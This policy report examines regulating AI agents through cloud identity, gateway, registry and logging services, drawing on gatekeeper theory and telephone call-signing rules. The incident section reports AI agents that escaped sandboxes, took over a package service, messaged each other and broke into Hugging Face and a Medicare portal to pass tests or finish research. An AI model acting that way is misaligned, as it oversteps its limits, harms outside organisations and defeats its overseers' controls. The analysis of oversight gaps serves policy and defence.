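# Regulating AI agents through cloud identity, gateway and logging services

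## How cloud platforms identify, route and record AI agents

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A company might use one to answer customers, sort support tickets or repair code. An agent's deployer is the organisation or person that puts it to use, and its model provider is the company that runs the AI model behind it. Many deployers run their agents on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Since 2025 these firms have sold services that give each agent an identity, pass its actions through a checkpoint and keep a record of what it did. A platform provider is a company that runs such services for other organisations' agents.

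Deployers buy these controls for their own security, but a government might also use them to protect everyone else, for example by requiring platform providers to keep records of what agents do or to halt an agent on order. Such a rule would make the provider a regulatory intermediary, a private firm that a government uses to observe or control the conduct of others. Airlines already play this role. Many countries fine an airline that flies in a passenger without the right papers, so airline staff check passports before boarding to enforce a rule that applies to the traveller. This works because airlines are also a chokepoint, meaning a service that many people depend on and few firms supply, so a rule on airlines reaches nearly everyone who arrives by air. Whether cloud services hold a similar position over agents depends first on how those services work.

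### Agents and tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. To do more, an agent needs tools, which are other programs that accept requests from it. Each request is known as a tool call. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) lists querying databases, sending messages and analysing documents as typical uses of tools.

*Policy Overview*, a page of AWS's developer documentation, gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The agent sends a message containing the name of a refund tool, an order number (12345) and an amount (450). The message follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which agents call tools. A program that offers tools in this format is an MCP server. The message comes with an access token, a short-lived digital pass that lets an agent use a service until the pass expires or someone revokes it. The token in the example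 contains a user number, the username "refund-agent" and a role. The recipient can therefore see who is calling and what the caller wants done without relying on the model's description of either.

Many agents have weaker credentials than this. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* describes a typical case, in which a developer pastes two personal tokens into an agent's settings file, one for the code-hosting site GitHub and one for the chat service Slack. The tokens do not expire, the file is unprotected, and afterwards nobody can tell the agent's actions from the developer's. Okta sells identity software and has an incentive to make the problem look serious, but a user of a rival product reports similar problems. Clark (2026), in *What’s new in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, quotes Kishor Patil, a manager at the retailer Best Buy, on past trouble with orphaned accounts,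 unclear ownership and permissions that kept growing. The quote is a testimonial in Google's own publicity, but it shows what customers think they are paying for.

### Identity, registry, gateway and audit log

An agent identity is a credential that distinguishes an agent from people, other software and other agents. It lets a deployer grant a permission to a refund agent alone, for example, and later withdraw it without locking out staff. Some agents act only under their own identity, while others have delegated access, meaning they act with a particular user's permissions. In Microsoft's (2026) examples, an agent that organises an employee's inbox uses delegated access, and an agent that sorts support tickets unaided uses its own identity.

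A registry is a list of known agents, or of the tools and destinations they may use. A gateway is a service through which an agent's traffic passes and which can allow, refuse or record each request, so it can stop a refund before any money moves. An audit log is a record of an agent's actions that others can check later. It depends heavily on the identity service, because an entry showing a refund at 14:05 is of little use to an investigator unless it also shows which agent sent the request and on whose behalf.

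### One tool call through Google's gateway

Google announced its Agent Gateway at its Cloud Next conference in spring 2026. Clark reports that Google opened it to all customers on 29 July, together with Agent Identity and Agent Registry. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* explains what happens to each outgoing call. As the vendor's own documentation, it describes the design but doesn't measure how well it withstands attack. Suppose the refund agent runs on Google's platform and the refund tool belongs to an outside payments company.

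The gateway intercepts the agent's call before it reaches the tool. It identifies the sender by its agent identity, which is a name in SPIFFE, an open format for labelling software. The agent must prove cryptographically that the name is its own.

Next, a Google component called IAP checks whether an access policy allows the agent to reach this destination. If the deployer has also set a boundary for the agent, the agent can reach only the resources inside it, whatever its other permissions.

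The gateway then looks up the destination in Agent Registry. If the payments company's tool is listed, the deployer can attach detailed rules to it. The deployer can also allow an unlisted destination by writing a policy for its web address. By default, the gateway refuses any request that matches no policy.

Calls that get this far may go through an optional content inspection. A filter called Model Armor scans for outgoing sensitive data and for prompt injection, which is text with hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. The deployer can add rules in plain language, for instance against unsafe combinations of tools, or let another company's software decide. If every check passes, the gateway forwards the call to the payments company. It also records the exchange and exports the record to Google's monitoring service, Agent Observability.

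The detail a gateway can extract from an agent's outgoing requests depends on their format. It can read the details of an MCP call, so a deployer can permit one tool on a server and forbid another. For other web traffic, it can block a destination but cannot extract those details, which matters to anyone who wants one rule to cover several providers. The gateway can also inspect the content of requests from people or programs to the agent, but the registry and access policies do not apply to them.

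The gateway governs agents in two Google environments, Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* also describes an extension to computing clusters outside Google's cloud, which is so far only in limited preview.

### How Amazon and Microsoft divide the same work

Amazon sells the controls as a set of services called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which went into preview on 16 July 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now available in preview* (2025), a deployer can use the services together or separately and with any model, including models that Amazon does not host. AgentCore Gateway gives an agent a single address for reaching its tools. AgentCore Identity checks who may invoke the agent. It also keeps a vault of the tokens the agent needs for outside services, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025). Since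 April 2026, AgentCore Identity has also handled on-behalf-of tokens, which implement delegated access.

Another component, Policy, decides whether to allow or refuse a call. Its documentation continues the refund example with a sample rule that lets the user "refund-agent" process a refund if the amount is below $500. The policy engine would allow a refund of $450 but deny one of $600, because no rule permits it. If the deployer has also written a rule that forbids a call, that rule always overrides any rule that permits it. The check is precise but narrow, because the engine compares only the user's name, the tool and the amount with the rule. It doesn't check whether the customer is owed the money, and under this sample rule ten refunds of $450 to the same fraudster would each pass.

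The engine does run policy outside the agent's code, so a model manipulated by a malicious message cannot rewrite the rules. In December 2026, AWS extended this idea with a preview of Greenlight. The service uses a language model to draft rules from a company's procedures and past tool calls, and a logic checker to look for conflicts among the rules. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that staff can see which recorded calls a proposed change would block before they accept the change. AgentCore Gateway can then enforce the approved rules.

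Microsoft started with the directory that companies already use to manage employees' accounts. Microsoft says Entra Agent ID issues identities to agents, records a human sponsor for each one, and assesses signs of risk before granting access. In one of Microsoft's examples, a deployer allows only agents approved by the human resources department to open that department's files. Agent 365, introduced in November 2025, provides the registry and the administrators' console. It costs $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents. Entra's network controls do part of the gateway's job and can restrict an agent to approved web destinations. They cover agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and agents on employees' own machines.

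Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by 17 November 2026. This figure counts registered agents, not agents whose traffic Microsoft can block. A preview from May 2026 also finds agents on Amazon's and Google's platforms and adds them to the inventory. Microsoft said that administrators would soon be able to start, stop and delete those agents too.

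Amazon was the last of the three to bring its registry out of preview, on 31 August 2026. AWS (2026) describes a catalogue with an approval procedure for new entries and a feature that detects agents already running in AgentCore. With that, all three firms had the main parts on general release:

| Service | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent Identity (July 2026) | AgentCore Identity (October 2025) | Entra Agent ID (April 2026) |
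| Registry | Agent Registry (July 2026) | AWS Agent Registry (August 2026) | Agent 365 (May 2026) |
| Gateway | Agent Gateway (July 2026) | AgentCore Gateway (October 2025), with Policy (March 2026) | Entra network controls in Agent 365 (May 2026) |
| Audit log | Agent Observability | AgentCore Observability (October 2025) | Activity and network logs in Entra |

Independent suppliers also sell some of these services, including Okta, whose own gateway is still a research release, and MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration company. Verma and Katkade (2026), in *Introducing Agent Gateway ISV ecosystem for security and governance*, list fourteen security firms whose products plug into Google's gateway. With Okta's product in place, Google's policy engine can rely on Okta to decide which agents may use which tools, so the firm that carries the traffic need not be the one that controls access.

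### Who sets the rules

In all these products the deployer decides what its agents may do. Google recommends that the deployer's staff issue the identities, register the destinations, write the access policies and set up the content filters before they switch on the gateway, perhaps at first in an audit mode that reports which calls it would have blocked. Amazon likewise leaves the rules to the customer's security, compliance and operations teams, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, covered a speech in which Ruba Borno, an AWS vice president, told the company's resellers that their customers could set the rules for agents in everyday words and leave the enforcement to Greenlight. Neha Rungta, another AWS executive, summed up the principle behind the product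 as "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions" (Albertson, *Agents at the center*, 2026).

Platform providers choose the defaults, and refusal by default is a consequential choice. Microsoft also supplies ready-made policies that block agents with a high risk rating. Running the system gives providers further power. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), a notice of 1 May, gave customers until 15 June to re-register their agents through a new interface and warned that agents still on the old one would stop working. The change was routine maintenance, unrelated to how any agent had behaved, but a regulator would want to know that a provider can disable agents across many customers by retiring an interface.

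Deployers write their rules to prevent losses to themselves, so the rules may not protect others. A bank will forbid its agent to send money to unknown accounts, but a company that wants its agent to send a million misleading messages will write a rule that permits them, and the gateway will let them through. The deployer can also run AgentCore's Policy in a log-only mode, in which the engine records a refusal for the $600 refund but lets it proceed. This mode is useful for testing, but it also means that the deployer decides whether the rules are enforced.

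A law that only required deployers to use a gateway would therefore achieve rather little. An effective law would also have to specify what the platform provider must record or refuse, regardless of the deployer's preferences. It would have to account for tokens that keep working for a while after revocation, and for agents that never pass through a gateway.

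## Finding which agents a rule would reach and choosing who must comply

A rule on platform providers reaches only the agents whose actions pass through their services. Before drafting one, an official needs to know roughly how many agents it would reach and which harmful ones it would miss. The official also has to ask whether platform providers are the best firms to regulate, since an agent that avoids every gateway still depends on a model and has to send its requests to somebody.

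### Where each provider's gateway stops

Google's Agent Gateway covers only two Google environments, Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise. According to Google Cloud, the gateway can check both incoming and outgoing requests for agents in Agent Runtime, but only outgoing requests in Gemini Enterprise. Because it reads tool details only in MCP traffic, it couldn't apply a rule about the refund tool if the refund agent sent its refund as an ordinary web request.

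Amazon's limit is different because deployers can buy AgentCore's services separately, so a company can host an agent with Amazon without turning on the gateway. Even with the gateway on, the policy engine checks only calls sent to the gateway's address. An agent with its own key to the payments company could call that company directly unless the deployer had blocked such calls.

Microsoft has the widest inventory of the three, but its network controls cover only some of the agents it lists, and they apply rules by web destination.

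If a statute applied to "agents on a managed platform", the phrase could mean agents that a provider hosts, agents in its registry or agents whose traffic it carries. The provider can refuse an agent's call only if it carries that agent's traffic.

### Agents that no cloud gateway carries

Some agents use a web browser as a person would, reading pages and clicking buttons, and may never send a message that names a tool or an amount. A gateway between the browser and the internet could block a shop's entire website, but enforcing a rule against purchases above $500 would require the purchase amount, which no MCP field supplies. The shop receives clicks and form entries that look much like a human customer's.

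When an AI company runs a consumer agent, it supplies the model, hosts the agent and chooses the controls, and the user has no gateway to configure. The company may well have something like a gateway inside its own systems, but a law whose definition included only services sold for other organisations' agents would not cover it.

Other agents run on the user's own machine. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as examples of software that turns a language model into an agent. On a laptop, such a program can often use any file or account that the user can. Google's gateway can check Claude Code when it connects to an agent on Google's cloud, but it can't monitor what else the program does on the laptop. The model provider usually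 can, because the laptop sends each step to the provider's servers.

That last observer is absent when an agent runs on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, concludes that when an open-weight model runs on a private machine, there is no shared system through which anyone could monitor it. Only the deployer and the services that receive the agent's requests can still notice anything.

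### How many agents organisations manage centrally

Good figures are scarce, and many of those available come from firms that sell management tools. Microsoft, for example, reports 50 million registered agents but gives no estimate of how many agents the organisations concerned run in total.

Surveys give slightly better evidence of how many agents organisations manage. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and their connections, surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff for its *State of AI Agent Security 2026*. On average, respondents' organisations actively monitored or secured a little under half of their agents. *AI agents: The new attack surface*, a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals commissioned by the identity company SailPoint, found that 82% of organisations used agents and 44% had policies for securing them. Both companies benefit if the gap between use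 and oversight looks large. But respondents can't count agents they don't know about, which would make the true managed share lower than they report.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise on the subject, share this suspicion. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, they write that most organisations now contain agents nobody approved and that directors are often unaware of them. They present this as their understanding without citing data, and they are promoting their own registration scheme. For planning, it seems safest to treat "about half" as an optimistic guess for large companies and to assume nothing about individuals.

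### A worked estimate of coverage

A calculation with assumed figures shows how quickly the gaps multiply. Suppose that 60% of agents run on managed platforms, that deployers route 70% of those through a gateway, and that the gateway can read 50% of the routed agents' actions in enough detail to apply a rule. None of these is a measurement. The covered share of all actions is then

0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.21, or 21%.

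This estimate is based on every agent taking the same number of actions. If the routed agents each took twice as many as the rest, the rule would reach about 30% of all actions. In both cases it would miss most of them, even though each assumption was fairly generous on its own.

Legislators might respond by requiring every agent on a managed platform to use the gateway. This would raise the second figure to 100% and coverage to 30% if no agents moved. But a deployer who dislikes the rule could move its agents to rented servers with no gateway, or to its own hardware. If the managed share fell from 60% to 40%, coverage would be 0.40 × 1.00 × 0.50, or 20%, which is slightly lower than with no mandate. The mandate would reduce coverage if the managed share fell below 42%, which would happen if more than three in ten of the managed agents left.

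The deployers who left would also differ from those who stayed. A hospital that wants identity checks and security support has good reasons to stay, while a fraudster has none. The same 20% could therefore account for far less of the harm than the original 21%. Payment regulators face displacement too, and its size depends on how much the rule burdens the people under it. A duty on the provider to keep a record gives an honest deployer little reason to move because it adds little burden, but a duty to refuse whole classes of action adds more.

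The third figure may be the easiest to raise. If more services accepted agents' requests in MCP or another format gateways can read, raising readability to 80%, coverage would reach about 34% without requiring anything of deployers.

### Would a gateway have stopped the incidents of 2026?

OpenAI disclosed several cases in 2026 in which its own agents did things it had not intended. These cases allow a more concrete test than assumed percentages do.

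The most serious incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was running an internal test of several models' hacking ability in July, with reduced safeguards. It meant to isolate the models from the internet, but it let them install software packages through a service it hosted, which could go online to fetch the packages. The agents exploited weaknesses in this service, used it to reach the internet and to leave each other messages, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the test. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity.

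OpenAI had built the model, deployed the agents and designed the test, so there was no customer and no customer-side gateway. A law requiring platform providers to log the actions of other organisations' agents would not have applied. Putting a checkpoint in the agents' path would not have been enough either. The package service, which was the permitted route out, was a checkpoint of sorts, and agents gained administrator rights over it. A government that relies on gateways would have to require that they withstand attack by the agents passing through them, and the vendors' documentation does not establish that they do.

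One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not learn how significant it was. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials, and this trace in identity records led staff to the company's agents the next day. Identity checks at Hugging Face would have had less evidence to work with, because the agents had used valid credentials that real users had exposed online.

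Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a second case, in which OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent failed to obtain unpublished data from an Australian institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Like the Hugging Face agents, it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The date comes from documents tabled in parliament; Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had first given it as 18 July. His government said the agent had obtained no personal information, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

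OpenAI was again both model provider and deployer. If it had routed this agent through a commercial gateway, an access policy might well have allowed the visit, because a government statistics site is a sensible destination for research on medical spending. The agent's requests would then have arrived as ordinary web traffic, which the gateway cannot parse as it can a tool call. An optional content filter might have caught the attack, but nobody has tested that. The gateway's log would have been more clearly useful. OpenAI recorded the incident internally only by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and wrote to the Australian agency responsible on 10 September. AsiaOne reports that Australian security agencies had not detected the breach before then, and that officials were unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them later that month.

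Further disclosures follow the same pattern. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports six cases from training and evaluation that involved unreleased models. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) covers four more, including two that OpenAI rated critical and did not find or disclose until months later. Huamani and Burke's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, found agents apparently from OpenAI attempting a crude and unsuccessful hack of a US Department of Education website. Transluce also found activity on other government sites that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. A website owner in that position cannot complain to the deployer, because nothing in the traffic shows who the deployer is.

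One set of incidents from 2026 does support gateway rules. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three occasions since April on which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that an outside vendor had left the models with internet access they should not have had, so they reached the companies without breaking out of anything. A gateway at the vendor, set to block unlisted destinations by default, would probably have stopped all three.

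AI companies found most of these cases by searching their own records. Companies that deploy agents for customer service or bookkeeping have not published comparable searches, so these cases are not evidence that such agents misbehave less often. But a rule covering only platform providers' customers would have missed the incidents that prompted governments to act. Australia now plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

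### Controls that assume a cooperative deployer

OpenAI wanted to contain its agents, but other deployers may want theirs uncontained. Ansari examines how well existing controls would work against such deployers. The study lists twenty mechanisms that a government could require of firms that run AI models. Six monitor what a model does, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful and seven enforce limits. The twenty include tracing requests to an account, signing tool calls cryptographically, checking an agent's actions against a policy and switching a deployment off.

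Ansari rated each mechanism from "currently deployable" to "speculative", mainly by reading vendors' public documentation as of May 2026. Commercial products already existed for fifteen of the twenty. Two more needed further integration, two needed research, and one, measuring each request's energy use, had no real basis yet. A second rater independently scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

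The fifteen are encouraging for a legislator worried about having to wait for new inventions, but "deployable" is a low bar. It means that at least one major provider has the underlying technology in use, not that the technology would satisfy a court or survive an attack. Isolating an agent's tools counts as deployable, for instance, although three of the four vendors leave most of that work to the customer. Some of the evidence for the off-switch consists of routine procedures for retiring old products. The study also examined only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closely, covered Amazon more briefly and left out Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service. The documentation it used predates the general release of Google's gateway.

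Ansari's more important result is that a mechanism's adequacy depends on the adversary. The study considers four kinds of adversary (the developer, the deployer, the user and someone who retrains the model) at three levels of capability. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are rated adequate against an unsophisticated user. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, none is rated adequate and seventeen are rated inadequate. This is because most of the mechanisms operate on a provider's platform, and a deployer that can run the model on its own equipment does not need that platform.

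Retraining threatens gateways less than it threatens many other controls. Someone who retrains a model can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but a separate policy engine will still reject a $600 refund. Ansari is deliberately pessimistic on this point and gives no credit for controls outside the model, so gateways may do somewhat better than the published scores.

However, all four adversaries in the scheme are people or organisations, so it leaves out agents that act against their deployer's wishes. At Hugging Face, agents worked around controls that their own deployer wanted to keep. Most of these mechanisms therefore need the deployer's cooperation, but cooperation alone is not enough.

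### When the law should use a gatekeeper

Lawyers have a theory for deciding when to place duties on an intermediary. Reinier Kraakman, an American legal scholar, set it out in *Gatekeepers* (1986). Gatekeeper liability, in Kraakman's sense, falls on a private party that can disrupt someone else's misconduct by withholding cooperation, as an accountant does by refusing to sign false accounts. Kraakman argued that it is likely to succeed under four conditions:

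1. Practicable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter serious misconduct.
2. Private incentives for the gatekeeper to intervene are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers would prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

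Agents meet the first condition only in some cases. Ordinary penalties should work on a bank whose agent mishandles customers' money, because the bank has assets, a licence and a known address. They will not work on a fraudster abroad who runs a thousand agents under invented company names, and an intermediary is most useful in cases like this.

The second condition holds fairly clearly. Platform providers sell protection to deployers and earn nothing extra for protecting third parties from those deployers. They have some reason to avoid scandal, but they lose money when they refuse a paying customer's traffic.

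The coverage calculation shows why the third condition is the weakest. A deployer can leave the gateway off, run the policy engine in log-only mode or move its agents off the platform. Airlines make good gatekeepers because passengers cannot easily reach another continent without them. Platform providers would be comparable gatekeepers only if leaving them were difficult, for example because banks and shops refused agents without a recognised identity.

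The provider's costs depend largely on what the law requires it to detect. Comparing an amount with a limit costs almost nothing, but working out whether a customer deserves a refund would require the deployer's files, and a provider facing liability for mistakes would be tempted to refuse anything doubtful. Narrow duties that a machine can check therefore meet Kraakman's conditions better than a general duty to prevent harm.

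### Four roles for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) applies similar thinking to the companies that rent out computing power for AI. It proposes that they could act as securers, protecting models and infrastructure from theft and tampering, and as record-keepers, telling governments who is using large amounts of computing power. They could also act as verifiers, checking whether customers follow the rules, and as enforcers, restricting or cutting off those who break them.

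The roles transfer to agents, but Heim and colleagues had in mind the training of very large models, where a few identifiable customers book enormous amounts of computing power for weeks. An agent's tool calls are small, numerous and generated by software, as Ansari points out about requests to AI models in general. A provider that can interview a customer who wants ten thousand chips cannot do the same before each refund an agent issues.

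Separating the roles is still useful because different firms suit different ones. A gateway operator is well placed to keep records and can enforce a simple rule on a single call. An identity provider can verify which agent is calling but learns little about what the agent does next. The Hugging Face incident suggests that securing the checkpoint comes first, since an agent that controls it can defeat the record-keeping, enforcement and identity checks.

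### Comparing the candidates

The table lists six kinds of organisation that a rule could place a duty on. The entries describe typical arrangements, and the large platform providers fill several of these roles. Google, for example, can be the model provider, cloud host, identity provider and gateway operator for the same agent.

| Candidate | What it sees | What it can stop | Incentive to act | How a deployer avoids it |
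|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text entering and leaving the model, including proposed tool calls | One customer's use of its models | Reputation and lawsuits, against lost sales | Use an open-weight model |
| Cloud host | Who pays, which machines run and how much they send | A machine or a whole account | Weak, since usage brings in revenue | Use another host or its own hardware |
| Identity provider | Sign-ins and the tokens it issues | New access, and old access once tokens lapse | Protects the paying deployer | Give the agent fixed keys |
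| Gateway operator | Each routed request, in detail if the format allows | A single action | Protects the paying deployer | Send traffic by another route |
| Deployer | The agent's purpose, instructions and results | Everything the agent does | Strong for its own losses, weak for harm to others | Conceal itself or operate from abroad |
| Receiving service | Requests that reach it and their effects | Requests to its own systems | Strong for its own systems | Make the agent look like a person |

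Of these intermediaries, only the gateway operator can block one bad refund while the rest of the business continues, but it is also among the easiest to avoid. A cloud host is harder to avoid because leaving one takes time and money. However, its main remedy is to shut down machines, which would stop the refund agent and everything else the company runs on them.

Debates about gateways tend to give model providers too little attention. Providers can see the tool calls their models propose even when the agent runs on a laptop or works through a browser, as long as the model runs on their servers. They also already discipline customers. Ansari describes Anthropic's published procedure, under which a safety team can slow, suspend and finally end a customer's access. But providers have only partial information. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers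 opt out of having their content stored. A provider also sees the tool calls a model proposes without necessarily learning what the tool then did.

US legislators have so far focused first on model providers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would place its duties on "covered AI developers", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. California has also targeted a provider, under existing law. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Both approaches fit the Hugging Face case well, since OpenAI held every relevant role. They would do less about a fraudster who runs an open-weight model on rented servers.

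Against that fraudster, the receiving service may be the last defence, because an agent has to contact a bank to steal from it, regardless of the agent's model or host. But receiving services had a mixed record in 2026. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI had noticed, while the Australian agency learned of its own from an email nearly three months later. Small organisations would struggle to do better, and a duty on them would put the burden of dangerous agents on the victims.

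### The American rule on remote access to AI chips

The United States chose to address a related problem through data centres. Chinese AI companies that could not import the most advanced chips were using them remotely in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a federal rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

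The choice fits Kraakman's criteria. American penalties have little effect on a laboratory in China, whereas a data centre needs chips that few companies make. Racks of advanced chips are also hard to hide and slow to replace, so a data centre's customers have fewer alternatives than someone who needs a place to run a single agent.

As a precedent for regulating agents, the rule supports a modest duty on cloud hosts to verify large customers, but gives much less support to a duty to judge tool calls. A data centre can comply by knowing who its customers are and how much computing power they use, which it needs to know for billing anyway. It does not need to know what any one program is doing. However, an agent can do serious damage while using too little computing power to reach such a threshold. The rule is also only weeks old, so its effect on evasion is not yet known.

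### The case for leaving the duty with deployers

A reasonable argument for placing no duties on intermediaries is that the deployer chose to use the agent, gave it instructions and permissions, and profits from its work. The deployer also knows whether a customer was owed $450, which a gateway operator cannot know. Courts can apply familiar law to deployers, too. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 decision in which a British Columbia tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that deployers can no longer treat it as unforeseeable when agents exceed their instructions, because companies have published incidents of this happening.

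Another advantage of a deployer's duty is that it applies wherever the agent runs. A company that moves its agent from Google's platform to a server in its basement escapes a rule on gateways but remains liable for what the agent does, so the duty gives it no reason to move. On paper, the duty covers all agents, including those that work through browsers and those on laptops.

The difficulty is finding out who broke the rule. A website owner who cannot tell whose agent caused damage cannot hold anyone liable in practice. Blycha and colleagues note that current technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Rules that deployers write for themselves do not fill this gap either.

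Deployers also have limited control over the other agents that theirs deal with. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A deployer can set and enforce controls alone only in the first kind. When its purchasing agent negotiates with an unknown seller's agent on the open internet, the deployer can limit only its own agent. The study assumes that the people in charge follow the rules they have agreed to, so if anything it understates the gaps that deployers acting alone would leave.

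Capable deployers don't always supervise their agents well either. OpenAI had major technical advantages over an ordinary company, but it still took almost two months to record the Medicare breach.

The stronger proposal is to keep deployers liable for what their agents do and give intermediaries smaller tasks that make this liability enforceable. Identity providers and gateway operators would keep records linking agents to deployers, and would refuse or halt specific traffic when the law clearly required it. Cloud hosts would verify their large customers. Model providers would be liable as deployers for the agents they run themselves, including unreleased agents they are testing. Agents leaving the platform would still be a problem, but a smaller one, because the law would still apply to them even though the platform no longer kept their records.

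The part of the rule that covers intermediaries should define systems by what they do, regardless of whether anyone sells them. A duty to secure and monitor any service that controls agents' access to the outside world would have applied to OpenAI's package service in July 2026, but a duty on vendors of agent gateways would not have.

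## What telephone regulation shows about duties placed on carriers

American telephone companies already have duties similar to those a law might place on platform providers. They must sign calls so that others can check where the calls came from, refuse traffic from firms the regulator has excluded, and build in a way for police to intercept calls under a court order. The signing and exclusion rules target illegal robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice, often to defraud the person who answers. The interception rule dates from 1994, and all three rules have been in force long enough to judge by their results.

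### How a carrier signs a call

Telephone networks used to display whatever number the caller's equipment supplied, so a fraudster could fake, or "spoof", a bank's number. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone regulator, to make carriers adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. STIR is a set of standards for authenticating a caller's number, and SHAKEN specifies how carriers apply them.

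The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, describes the procedure:

1. The carrier registers with an administrator chosen by the industry's governance body and receives a token. It presents the token to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues a digital certificate. Certificates expire, so the carrier must keep its token valid to obtain new ones.
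2. When a customer places a call, the carrier puts the calling number, its own name and one of three attestation levels into a short piece of data, and signs it with a private key.
3. The signed data travels with the message that sets up the call, through any carriers in between.
4. The recipient's carrier uses the matching public key to check that the data is genuine. It can then use the result to help decide whether to block the call.

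The attestation level tells the recipient's carrier how much the signing carrier claims to know:

| Level | What the signing carrier asserts | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use this number | A clinic calls from a number its carrier assigned |
| B | It knows the customer but not whether the customer may use this number | An office phone system displays a number from another carrier |
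| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | A call arrives from abroad |

Almost 2,000 carriers take part, according to STI-GA (2026), the governance body's annual report. The fees are modest, from $450 a year for the smallest carriers to $97,500 for the largest. A narrow rule change seems to have raised participation sharply. Carriers could once have their calls signed with another firm's certificate, which obscured who was responsible. In 2024 the FCC ordered each carrier to use its own certificate, and more than 550 carriers joined in 2025, up from just over 100 the year before.

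### How many calls arrive signed

More than four years after the deadline, most calls still seemed to arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that about 42% of calls arrived signed, with 30.1% at level A, 3.3% at level B and 8.3% at level C. TransNexus sells call-signing software and draws its figures from its customers' traffic, so this is not a national count.

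The average combines very different rates for large and small carriers. According to TNS (2026), a company that sells call-analysis services, 85% of the calls that the biggest American carriers exchanged with one another in 2025 were signed, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller carriers. The rate for the biggest carriers was almost the same in 2024, at 86% (TNS, 2025), so the remaining problem is mostly in calls that involve smaller carriers.

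Much of it comes from old equipment. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet protocol networks, and many smaller carriers still run older switched circuits. A call that crosses one of these circuits loses its signature, even if the carriers at both ends have modern networks. If, for example, nine in ten connections between carriers could pass on a signature, a call that crossed four connections would have about a 66% chance of keeping its signature (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

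Congress knew about the problem, and the TRACED Act let the FCC give carriers with older networks more time if they ran a programme to limit illegal calls. The extra time was reasonable for a rural carrier that couldn't afford new switches at once, but it left fraudsters a route on which nobody would expect a signature. Eight of the organisations that commented in the FCC's 2025 review of the system named older networks as a weakness, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. The FCC has since proposed that carriers refuse any unsigned call that reaches them over an internet-based connection.

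Agent gateways have a similar gap when agents work through a browser. The telephone case suggests that an exemption for formats the system cannot handle may last for years and attract the traffic the rule was meant to catch.

### Why a signed call can still be a fraud

A carrier that signs a call at level A confirms that the customer may use the number, but not what the customer will use it for. A fraudster can therefore rent a number, pay the bill and receive an accurate A for every call. The FCC (2025) said in December that robocallers had got round its protections by exploiting the growing number of internet phone companies with access to phone numbers.

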